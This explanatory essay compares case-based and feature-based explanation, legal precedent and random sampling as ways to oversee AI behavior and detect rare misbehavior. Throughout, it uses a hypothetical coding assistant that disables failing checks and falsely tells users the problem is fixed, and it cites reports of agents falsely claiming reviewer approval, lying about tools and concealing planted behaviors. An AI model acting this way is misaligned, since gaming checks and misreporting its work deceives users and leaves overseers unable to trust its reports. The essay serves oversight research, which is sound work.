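# Case-based and feature-based explanation in the oversight of AI behavior

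## What does it mean to explain an AI's behavior by cases or by features?

Case-based and feature-based explanations are two ways to show someone why an AI system did what it did. A case-based explanation presents particular episodes, such as a conversation the system had last week or past examples that resemble the one in question. A feature-based explanation identifies parts of the input or the model, such as the words in a prompt that pushed the output one way or the patterns inside the model that were active at the time. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, developed much of this vocabulary for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories like "approve" and "reject". People now use the same ideas to oversee language models that write code and act for hours on their own.

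Here, an overseer is a person, or an AI working for one, who must judge whether an AI system behaves acceptably. The overseer's first difficulty is the volume of material to review. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times. The run came to almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and sub-agents produced 89% of them. A score for the finished paper would not show the strategies the agent dropped or any attempt to game the evaluation. *Transect* argues that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) assumes that nobody will read all of a large set of transcripts. It advises reading some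 in full and only the start and end of others.

Most records of AI behavior that no one reads are harmless, but a few episodes matter a great deal. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, describes a small minority in which agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them, or falsely claimed a reviewer's approval.

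Suppose a coding assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions. In 100 of them, an automated check on the code fails, and the assistant disables the check and reports the problem fixed. The rate of a behavior is the share of cases, in a stated distribution of use, in which it occurs, so the rate here is 0.01%. The rate depends on the distribution chosen. If a check fails in one session out of ten, the rate among those sessions is 0.1%, ten times higher, even though the assistant is the same.

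### Explanation by cases

A case is one concrete episode of behavior with its context, which can determine how the behavior is judged. Under the scoring rules in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an agent that adds a missing field to a test's sample data has repaired a broken test, while an agent that deletes the failing assertion has gamed it. If the user knowingly told the agent to skip the check, there is no fault. An overseer therefore needs the surrounding session as well as the changed line of code to have a complete case.

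One of the four common forms of case-based explanation is to show similar past cases. For example, *EUCA* (2021) suggests explaining a model's price for a house by showing nearby houses of similar size and age. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) defines similar examples as the ones closest to the input under study, usually drawn from the training data, but leaves open how to measure closeness. Distance between raw inputs reflects the data more than the model, so many methods measure distance between the model's internal representations. Even then, a viewer can misread the resemblance. For instance, someone shown two red, round objects may think the color matters when the model relied on shape.

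Prototypes are cases chosen because they represent many others. A bank might explain its loan model with one typical approved application and one typical rejected one. According to Poché and colleagues, most methods select prototypes without using the model, so those prototypes summarize the data.

Influential training examples are the ones that most shaped the model. If a spam filter blocks a charity's newsletter, for instance, the influential examples might be fake charity appeals that somebody had labeled as spam. In *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR*, Weber, Shrestha and Johs (2021) distinguish explanation by influence from explanation by similarity, with good reason, since only the first makes a claim about cause. They regard the lack of causal attribution as the core problem with similarity methods.

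The last form is transcript review, in which the overseer reads a record of what the system did. One example is the public collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, whose editors score each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions). A transcript records the behavior itself, whereas similar cases, prototypes and influential examples mostly come from the training data and help explain an output indirectly.

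### Explanation by features

A feature is a property of an input, or a direction in a model's activations, that researchers treat as one unit of explanation. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one position in a text.

The oldest of the three forms assigns scores to input features. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes these scores as values that people generally interpret as each feature's contribution to a given prediction. For a rejected loan, the applicant's debt might have a large score toward rejection, and a steady job might have a small score against it. LIME, a popular method, computes scores by altering the input in many small ways, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple linear model to the results. SHAP, another popular method, uses a rule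 from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

Internal features are patterns in a model's activations. A single neuron in a language model tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give as examples a feature for Arabic text, one for citations in scientific papers, and a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Anthropic's researchers manipulated to make a chatbot mention the bridge in every response.

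A sparse autoencoder measures how strongly each feature is active on a text, but it doesn't name the features. To name one, researchers usually give a language model some texts on which the feature is high and some on which it is low, and ask what the high ones share. The label therefore depends on these cases. If none of them involves a disabled check, the label is unlikely to mention disabled checks, even if the feature is high on texts that do involve them.

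A circuit is a set of connected internal features that together carry out a computation. For example, a circuit for addition might connect features for the two numbers to later features for parts of their sum. Describing a circuit explains what the model does with the things its features represent.

### Access, graders and audits

Black-box methods use only a system's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also read or change its activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes these levels of access and adds another, outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation and deployment details.

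The distinction between cases and features is separate from the distinction between black-box and white-box methods. LIME produces feature scores and needs only the model's inputs and outputs. A search for similar cases that measures distance in activations needs access to the model's internals. Finding influential examples requires the training data, which an outside auditor with ordinary query access does not have.

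No person can read a million sessions, so overseers hand much of the reading to graders, which are models that read a case and score it for a stated kind of misbehavior. Simple text search is cheaper but can miss cases that use different wording. When Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by matching words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they missed clear refusals that were phrased differently. The graders in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* use long rubrics. Under one rubric, the grader lists every mechanism meant to check the agent's work, decides whether each applies, looks for an act that weakened it, and then looks for the user's permission. The grader marks whether the behavior is present, whether that was hard to judge, and whether the behavior was severe. A second model then argues against each severe verdict before deciding whether it stands.

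Graders make mistakes, and they produce more text for someone to check. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement among several graders is evidence only of consistency. To learn whether the graders are right, someone has to compare their grades with a known answer, usually an expert's judgment.

An alignment audit is a systematic search for unwanted goals or behaviors in a model. Auditors use both cases and features. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, audits take a great deal of expert time, and it is hard to know afterwards whether an audit caught everything. To save expert time, the paper presents auditing agents, which are AIs that conduct all or part of an audit using tools for chatting with the model under study, searching its training data and reading its internal features.

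Their answer to the other obstacle depends on planted behaviors, which are faults that researchers train into a test model to check auditing methods against a known answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them further not to confess. Their auditing agent can use black-box tools, such as writing the first words of a reply and letting the model continue. It can also use white-box tools, such as an SAE, or steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model toward honesty or confession.

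### Local explanation, global explanation and discovery

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as an assistant's decision to disable a check in a particular session. A global explanation describes what the system tends to do. Cases and features can each give either kind of explanation. Among cases, the nearest past case is a local explanation, a set of prototypes is a global one, and influential examples can be found for one output or for the model as a whole. Scores on input features are local when they explain a single loan application and global when they are averaged over thousands.

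Global explanations are useful for understanding how a system works in general. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) says that global methods "describe average behavior". Because 99.99% of the coding assistant's sessions are ordinary, a description of its average behavior can be accurate in every detail and contain nothing about disabled checks.

How much would that description be worth? Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a measure. Start from a decision, such as whether to release the assistant or hold it back, and assign a utility to each action in each possible state of the world. Write R(∅) for the best expected utility an ideal decision-maker can reach from prior beliefs alone, and R(V) for the best it can reach after seeing some signal V. The value of the signal is

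Δ = R(V) − R(∅).

If the signal would never change the decision, Δ is zero. Suppose an account of the assistant's typical behavior would be the same with or without the 100 bad sessions. Then even if the account is faithful, it has no value for deciding whether those sessions should stop a release.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal agent who already has the input and the output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Explanations help real people because people fail to extract all the information in the input and output. For most of the million sessions, though, the overseer sees neither. An explanation of a bad session can't help until somebody knows there is a bad session to explain.

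Discovery means finding a fault that nobody has named. In their defense of SAEs, Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks where the concept is an input, as when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks where it is an output, as when someone asks which concepts predict that readers will click on a headline. They call a concept "unknown" if the person asking could not have specified it beforehand, though it may be familiar once they see it. The disabled checks in the example are unknown in this sense because, although programmers know about such faults, nobody thought to put this one on the list for this assistant.

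A sufficiently accurate grader with a rubric for disabled checks could pick out the 100 sessions from all 1,000,000, but somebody must first think of the fault and write the rubric. Dubois and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this dependence, such as starting with a broad instruction to identify any errors, or giving the grader an "other" category with room for an explanation. The comparison between cases and features also depends on discovery, because a local explanation comes after somebody has picked out the bad output, and a global one can be correct without covering that output.

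An overseer who suspects nothing about the coding assistant would see nothing wrong in its prototypes, which would be sessions such as a bug fix, a new function or a tidied file. A random sample of 100 transcripts would most likely contain no bad session. Similar past cases and influential training examples would start to help once the overseer had found one bad session. The similar cases might be other sessions with skipped tests, and the influential examples might include code in which a programmer had commented out a failing test. If the overseer does open one of the 100 bad transcripts, the misbehavior is hard to dispute, because the transcript shows the assistant disabling a failing check and telling the user that the problem is fixed.

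If the same overseer used features instead, scores on input features for a bad session might highlight the error message or the user's demand for a passing build, but someone would still have to find the session first. A list of the internal features active across the assistant's work might include one for skipped tests or one for false reassurance. The overseer could notice that feature without having read a bad transcript, then search for the sessions where it is most active. A circuit might connect a feature for "the test still fails" to one for "skip it". Using internal features this way depends on the dictionary containing them and on somebody labeling them well. A feature for skipped tests would presumably be just as active when a user asks what a skipped test is, so the overseer would still have to read the sessions.

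## What do legal precedent and case-based reasoning teach about judging by cases?

An overseer who reads a bad transcript has to decide how serious it is, and reviewers of similar transcripts should reach the same verdict. Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, try to judge similar cases consistently by following earlier decisions. Since the 1980s, AI researchers have also built programs that reason from past cases. Both groups had to work out what makes an old case a good guide to a new one.

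### The case-based reasoning cycle

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. An early program of this kind, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) divided the method into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

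One of their examples is a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks ago. To retrieve a case, a program lists the relevant features of the new problem, looks for stored cases that match, and picks the best. To reuse it, the program copies the old solution or adapts it to the differences between the two cases. To revise the solution, the program tests it in the real world or asks a teacher, and repairs it if it fails. Finally, the program retains whatever is likely to be useful and indexes it for future searches.

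In oversight, the stored solution would be a ruling, such as "violation" or "acceptable". Suppose the coding assistant deletes a failing test. A program finds an earlier session in which the assistant did much the same, and suggests that session's ruling. A reviewer then checks the suggestion against the full transcript and stores the result. Skipping this check would be risky because later reviewers will copy any mistaken ruling in the collection.

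Retrieval depends on choosing good features. The physician's memory helps him only if the two patients share important symptoms, and Aamodt and Plaza note that shared hair color would not help. Some programs compare cases by surface resemblance, while others use general knowledge of the field. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stored a causal explanation with each patient's case and indexed the case mainly by the medical states in that explanation. Programs with little background knowledge need relatively many examples. An overseer who knows of only one disabled check does not have that many, so the choice of features matters more.

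### Analogy needs a test of likeness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, which a court follows because the earlier case is the same as the new one in the respects that matter, from analogy, which it follows because the two cases are similar. Edward Levi, an American legal scholar, described the process in 1948 as reasoning by example. A judge notices a similarity between two cases, states the rule implicit in the first, and applies that rule to the second.

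Reasoning by analogy requires deciding which similarities matter. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) discusses Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who defends analogy as the core of legal reasoning but accepts that any two things are alike and different in infinitely many ways. A lawyer therefore needs "a theory of relevant similarities and differences", which analogy cannot supply by itself. Caputo also recalls an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in which a father takes off his hat before entering a church to show his son how to behave. The boy cannot tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy, or even whether it matters which hand his father used.

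Nobody can apply a precedent without a view, stated or not, of which features make the earlier case similar to the new one. Two of a coding assistant's sessions might involve the same test file and error message, but the assistant repairs the test in one and deletes the failing assertion in the other. A reviewer who matched the sessions by file and error message would give both the same ruling.

Sunstein argues that people can often agree on the relevant features without agreeing on much else, which he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". One reviewer may object to deleting the assertion because the deletion misled the user, and another because it let broken software through. They can still agree that deleting a failing test and hiding the deletion is a violation, and use that ruling in later cases.

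This seems right but incomplete. Sunstein later conceded that analogy needs some theory to choose among possible similarities. His example of a bad analogy is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilize people against their will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilization to compulsory vaccination. As Sunstein reads the case, Holmes was really reasoning from a very broad principle of public welfare, which he had not checked against the full range of relevant precedents. Precedent does not constrain a reviewer who can choose the verdict first and then the similarity that supports it.

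### When an earlier ruling binds a later one

Kevin Ashley's program HYPO made the comparison of cases more explicit by comparing them along dimensions specific to trade-secret law, such as how many outsiders had learned the secret. According to Aamodt and Plaza, it used precedents to build and assess arguments for both parties instead of producing a single answer. But Gates, Leake and Wilkerson found in *Cases are King* that people rated a program's explanations lower when the closest opposing case appeared beside the closest supporting one.

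Later researchers often replaced dimensions with factors. A factor is a relevant fact that is either present or absent and favors one side. The philosopher John Horty used factors to define exactly when an old decision constrains a new one. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) starts from the idea that a court must decide consistently with how earlier courts weighed the reasons before them.

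Suppose the people who review the coding assistant have agreed on six factors. Three count toward a violation:

- V1: the assistant disabled a check.
- V2: it told the user that the problem was fixed.
- V3: the code handles payments.

The others count against a violation:

- A1: the check had been failing at random for weeks.
- A2: the user had demanded a passing build within the hour.
- A3: the assistant left a comment in the code marking the disabled check.

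The first session to reach a reviewer has every factor except A3. She rules it a violation, and gives as her reason that the assistant disabled a check and then told the user the problem was fixed. Her reason, V1 and V2 together, prevailed over everything on the other side. The ruling therefore records a weighing:

{V1, V2} > {A1, A2}

Adding factors on the left can only strengthen the argument for a violation, and removing factors on the right can only weaken the argument against one. So any set containing both V1 and V2 outweighs any set made up only of A1, A2 or both. Later reviewers may rule as they see fit, provided their weighings do not contradict this one.

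| New session | Toward a violation | Against | Must the reviewer find a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | V1, V2, V3 | A1 | Yes |
| C | V1, V2 | A1, A2 | Yes |
| D | V1, V2, V3 | A1, A2, A3 | No |
| E | V1, V3 | A1 | No |

Session B is an a fortiori case, meaning the argument for the earlier result applies even more strongly. Everything that counted toward a violation is still there, and the user's deadline, which counted against one, is gone. If the first session was a violation, this one must be too.

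Session C is less obvious, because the code does not handle payments. Under the result model, which compares only facts and outcomes, a reviewer could decide either way. Horty's reason model also includes the reason the first reviewer gave. She did not rely on the payments, so her reason covers session C too.

In session D the assistant left a comment about the disabled check. The new reviewer can distinguish the earlier ruling, which means pointing to a relevant difference and deciding the other way, but she must cite the comment. If she excused the assistant only because the check was unreliable, she would be ranking A1 above V1, V2 and V3 combined, which would contradict the first ruling. A reason that includes A3 would be consistent with that ruling. In session E the assistant admitted to the user that it had disabled the check, so the first reviewer's reason does not apply.

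The result depends heavily on the list of factors. If the list left out comments in the code, session D would look identical to the first session and the reviewer would have to call it a violation. Factors also don't capture degree, so disabling one check counts the same as disabling four hundred. Models that bring back dimensions can account for degree by recording which direction of change favors which side.

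Reviewers who work separately will sometimes contradict each other, but most models of this kind assume that the existing rulings are consistent. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto drops this assumption and shows that past rulings can still sensibly constrain new ones. Theorists have also long argued over whether following precedent means applying rules or drawing analogies. *Aarm Wrestling* compares a leading account of each kind and concludes that the better choice depends on the theorist's goals and assumptions about law. For an overseer who wants many reviewers to be consistent, Horty's version has the advantage that a program can check it.

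### Which disputes produce precedents

Courts rule only on the cases people bring to them. Hart argued, as Caputo recounts, that most rules have a clear center and a vague edge. People usually apply a rule at its center, where nobody needs a judge. Contentious cases tend to come from the edge, where people disagree enough to go to court. If a park bans vehicles, for example, a lawsuit is more likely to be about an electric scooter than a truck.

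George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave an economic account of this selection in 1984. The core of it is a simple calculation about when parties settle. Let *p* be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and *q* the defendant's estimate of the same chance. Let *J* be the sum at stake, and *c* and *d* the two sides' trial costs. The plaintiff should accept any offer above *pJ* − *c*, and the defendant should be willing to pay up to *qJ* + *d*. No settlement suits both of them if

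(*p* − *q*)*J* > *c* + *d*.

With $100,000 at stake and trial costs of $15,000 each, the parties go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 30 percentage points. They would settle a clear case, where they might put the plaintiff's chances at 95% and 90%, but go to trial in a doubtful one, where they might say 70% and 35%. Priest and Klein concluded that if both sides have equal stakes and estimate their chances fairly accurately, plaintiffs will win about half of the cases tried. That would hold even if most plaintiffs, including those who settled, had strong claims.

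Precedent therefore shows where boundaries are contested, and is a poor guide to typical conduct. Suppose the coding assistant misbehaves in 0.01% of sessions, but its reviewers ruled only on sessions that users had complained about and found violations in half of the 1,000 they reviewed. Nobody could infer from these rulings that the assistant misbehaves half the time, or work out the true rate.

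Complaints would also miss misbehavior that the assistant had concealed. A dispute starts only if someone knows that something went wrong, and a user who is falsely told that the problem is fixed has no reason to object. For rare, hidden faults, this gap is more serious than the lack of ordinary sessions, which the overseer can easily find elsewhere.

### Precedents for AI decisions

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first posted in 2023) tested whether precedents guide decisions better than written rules do. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as members of two groups with different experiences of online abuse would rate them. The 95 participants included 35 from Reddit and 60 from a survey platform.

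For each new comment or post, a program retrieved the 15 past cases with the most similar text, along with the decisions on them. It measured similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The participant marked each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable. The program then derived a decision from the chosen precedents, even if the participant would have decided differently. In the comparison condition, participants saw the community's guidelines or the rating instructions, ticked the rules they had used, and made their own decision. Chen and Zhang also ran both procedures with language models.

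Accuracy here means agreement with the decisions or ratings already on record for each group. The table gives the gain from precedents over written rules, in percentage points.

| Group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts but not been a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | +23.3 | +23.9 |
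| Reddit's Games community | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large, but most depended on making the precedents binding. Chen and Zhang also asked participants for their own final decision after reviewing the retrieved cases. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not statistically significantly more accurate than decisions from written rules. The participants could pick out suitable precedents, but reading them did not make their own verdicts match the group's. In AmItheAsshole, by contrast, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions from the rules, and Chen and Zhang suspect that the community's lenient standards contributed to the difference.

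The experiment also tests the claim that precedents need features, because nobody in it had to name one. The embedding measured similarity without labels, and participants marked a case as applicable without saying why, a shortcut Chen and Zhang took to save labor. The procedure worked, so people can evidently apply a precedent without stating the features they rely on. They were still using some, since the instructions told them to look for substantially similar circumstances. If those features aren't recorded, a second reviewer can see which precedents the first one chose but can't tell whether the choice rested on the deleted assertion or on the name of the file.

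High agreement with a group's recorded decisions is less encouraging for rare misbehavior than it looks. It is a good measure of whether a method has captured what the group usually decides, but a method could score very well on it and still get every one-in-ten-thousand case wrong.

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) focused more on building a collection of cases than on testing one. They gathered 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what its legal strategy should be. In six workshops, twenty legal experts discussed which of five styles of answer, ranging from a refusal to specific advice with facts, would be appropriate. The experts also named the "key dimensions" that affected their judgment. For the game company, these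 included where it operated and whether any of its users were minors.

GPT-4 then wrote variations of each question along the experts' dimensions. In one version the advertisers collect no data, and in another they collect it and share it with the company. In the last step of the plan, members of the public rate how appropriate and harmful each answer would be, and correct variations that make no sense. The paper is a proposal with preliminary examples, and Feng and colleagues did not test whether such a repository changes how a model behaves.

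These projects show that selection by dispute comes from how courts receive cases, not from precedent itself. Feng and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which people's values might conflict, so their collection is biased like a court's. Chen and Zhang drew their precedents at random from existing datasets, using a tenth of the data for each group. An overseer could do the same with the coding assistant's sessions. A random tenth of 1,000,000 sessions would contain about 10 of the 100 bad ones, but somebody would have to rule correctly on 100,000 sessions before adding them to the collection.

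Caputo is sympathetic to this line of work and has since begun collaborating with the team behind it. He thinks cases can give content to principles like "be fair", which a model would otherwise interpret by whatever the words meant in its training data. He objects to letting experts choose the dimensions, because their choice narrows the possible meanings before the public has any say. It also leaves developers unable to predict fully how a model will extend the cases to a new one. He proposes that the public choose the principles, a language model generate cases that test them, and people judge the cases and explain their answers. That would broaden the list of relevant features, though the cases the model generates would also reflect some view of what matters.

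Caputo, who wrote most of his essay in the spring of 2024, reports that nobody had by then used the method to train or align a large language model. Chen and Zhang's experiment is consistent with this, because they gave precedents to off-the-shelf models in prompts and did no training.

### Cases that nobody has brought forward

Precedent settles only the questions someone has already brought forward. Until a reviewer opens one of the coding assistant's 100 bad sessions, the collection has no ruling on disabled checks, and a search for similar cases would probably return ordinary bug fixes that reviewers had found acceptable. A hurried reviewer who accepted those as precedents would clear the bad session, and if precedents were binding, it would be harder for anyone to object.

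Chen and Zhang's results include a mild version of this problem. When they retrieved only a few past cases, sometimes none had the right decision, so even a perfect choice among them would have produced the wrong answer. Retrieving more cases solved this in their data, but it would not help an overseer whose whole collection lacks the relevant ruling. Reviewers can mark every retrieved case as inapplicable, and an overseer could treat that as a reason to read the session closely. However, a session in which the assistant hid what it did may look very much like a bug fix.

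Defenders of precedent can reply that it is meant for deciding later cases, not for finding the first one. Feng and colleagues accept that new questions may have no close precedent and say that people will have to add them to the repository. Once a reviewer has ruled on one disabled check, other reviewers can decide sessions like B and C without a new debate, even months later. Without the ruling, one reviewer might excuse the assistant because of the user's deadline and another might not. A grader can also use the reason given for the ruling to search the remaining sessions for a disabled check followed by a claim that the problem was fixed.

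This reply is sound, but it requires accepting most of the objection. A mistaken first ruling would also spread as consistently as a correct one.

Generated variations partly avoid the problem, because reviewers can rule on situations before they arise in practice. But the language model varies each case only along the dimensions it is given. If the list includes the involvement of minors, the model will write a version of the game company's question in which children play the games. If nobody has listed tampering with checks as a dimension for the coding assistant, the model has no instruction to write a session in which the assistant disables a check.

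## How rare a behavior can a sample of cases reveal?

An overseer who reads randomly chosen sessions doesn't need a list of faults to look for, because anything the coding assistant does can turn up. But a rare behavior is unlikely to appear unless the sample is very large.

### The arithmetic of random reading

Let *p* be the rate of a behavior and *n* the number of sessions the overseer draws. One session is free of the behavior with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, all *n* are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one instance is

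1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The coding assistant disables a check and conceals having done so in 100 of 1,000,000 sessions, so *p* is 1/10,000. An overseer who reads 200 random transcripts has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^200, or about 2%, of seeing at least one of these sessions. For a 95% chance, she must read about 30,000 transcripts, the number *n* at which 0.9999^*n* falls to 0.05. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

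| Rate of the behavior | Chance of seeing it in 200 sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 3,000,000 |

The last column follows the rule of three. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*pn*), and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, so the overseer needs roughly 3/*p* sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. For example, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a behavior with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 responses. Conversely, if the overseer reads *n* sessions and finds nothing, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

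A clean sample of 200 transcripts is therefore weak evidence. It rules out rates above 1.5%, but a 1.5% rate would mean 15,000 bad sessions in the million.

The rule also assumes that the reader recognizes every instance of the behavior. If she notices only half of the disabled checks, she needs 60,000 transcripts instead of 30,000. Missing half seems quite possible if she spends five minutes on each transcript, especially when the assistant has told the user that everything is fixed.

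### Handing the reading to a grader

Suppose a grader reads all 1,000,000 sessions. It flags 90% of the bad sessions (its recall), or 90 of 100, and mistakenly flags 1% of the ordinary ones (its false-positive rate), or 9,999 of 999,900. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions is bad, even though the grader classifies about 99% of all sessions correctly, because there are about 10,000 ordinary sessions for every bad one.

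Reading all 10,089 flagged sessions would take about 840 hours, or five months of full-time work. But an overseer who only wants to discover that the fault exists can read them in random order and have a 95% chance of finding a true case within about 330 sessions. That takes about 28 hours, compared with 2,500 without the grader.

But the number of flags is a poor guide to the rate. An assistant that never disabled a check would still produce about 10,000 flags, and that number would typically vary by chance by about 100 in either direction. The 100 bad sessions add only about 89 flags. To estimate the rate, the overseer has to read a random sample of the flagged sessions and count the true cases. She can expect about nine in a sample of 1,000. She also needs an estimate of recall, because the flagged sessions don't include the cases the grader missed.

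For true cases to make up half of the flags, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000. Rechecking the flagged cases with another grader that has the same error rates would leave 81 true cases and 100 false ones if the two graders' mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because both graders might overlook the user's message, early in a long session, giving permission to skip the check.

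### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has applied large-scale sampling to models that it has not yet released. It calls the method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw recent conversations with an existing model at random, and cut each one off after a user's message.
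2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and use the share of flagged replies as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

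Because ordinary users wrote the prompts, the share of bad replies estimates how often such replies occur in actual use, which a test made of difficult prompts can't do.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four ChatGPT models, GPT-5 through GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 categories of behavior. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI does not allow, such as help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

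The median forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, the same rate as disabled checks in the coding example, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15. OpenAI puts the largest errors at roughly ten times the median error. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included both very good and very bad ones. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

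| Behavior | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the method could predict if a behavior would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them and the existing test for 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 and the existing test for 16.

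The simulation did not clearly beat the much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors but no better on average. It did better where a forecast matters most, among the 11 behaviors whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8. The team had registered its hypotheses in advance. The team improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but finalized the new forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

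Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved. The researchers checked this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the real service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the graders measured the true rates. The same graders produced both the forecast and the later measurement, so the forecast could still look perfect if a grader missed half of all lies about tools both times. False positives must have been rare for some categories, though. The self-harm grader flagged only 3.7 of every 100,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, so its false-positive rate on that traffic cannot have been much above 0.004%.

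#### Calculator hacking

The audit in the third step is the part relevant to discovering new behaviors. OpenAI knows of one new kind of misalignment that entered ChatGPT during the period. In this behavior, which OpenAI named calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and it revealed the behavior, so OpenAI could have found it before release.

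The audit found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 without anyone having to name the fault first, which is a success for case-based methods. But calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior OpenAI measured. Williams and colleagues accept that finding one fairly common behavior is limited evidence of what the audit can detect. It is little evidence that the audit would notice a behavior that occurred in only three of 200,000 replies.

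#### What sets the floor

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, a limit set by the number of replayed conversations. For three of the models, OpenAI drew about 200,000 conversations each, so a behavior at that rate would appear once on average and would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all. By the rule of three, a behavior needs a rate of at least 1 in 67,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing in 200,000 conversations.

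Faults that nobody has named must be more common for a sample to reveal them. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had about 700,000 real conversations. They assumed that their audit would reliably recognize a new kind of misbehavior if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, a rate at which they would expect 20 instances. If one instance had been enough, as it might be for a named fault with a good grader, they could have used the same conversations to rule out faults above a rate of about 1 in 233,000.

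Finding a behavior that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much computing power. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Replaying 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require replaying 30 million. Replaying old conversations also can't reveal a failure that depends on a tool users didn't have at the time.

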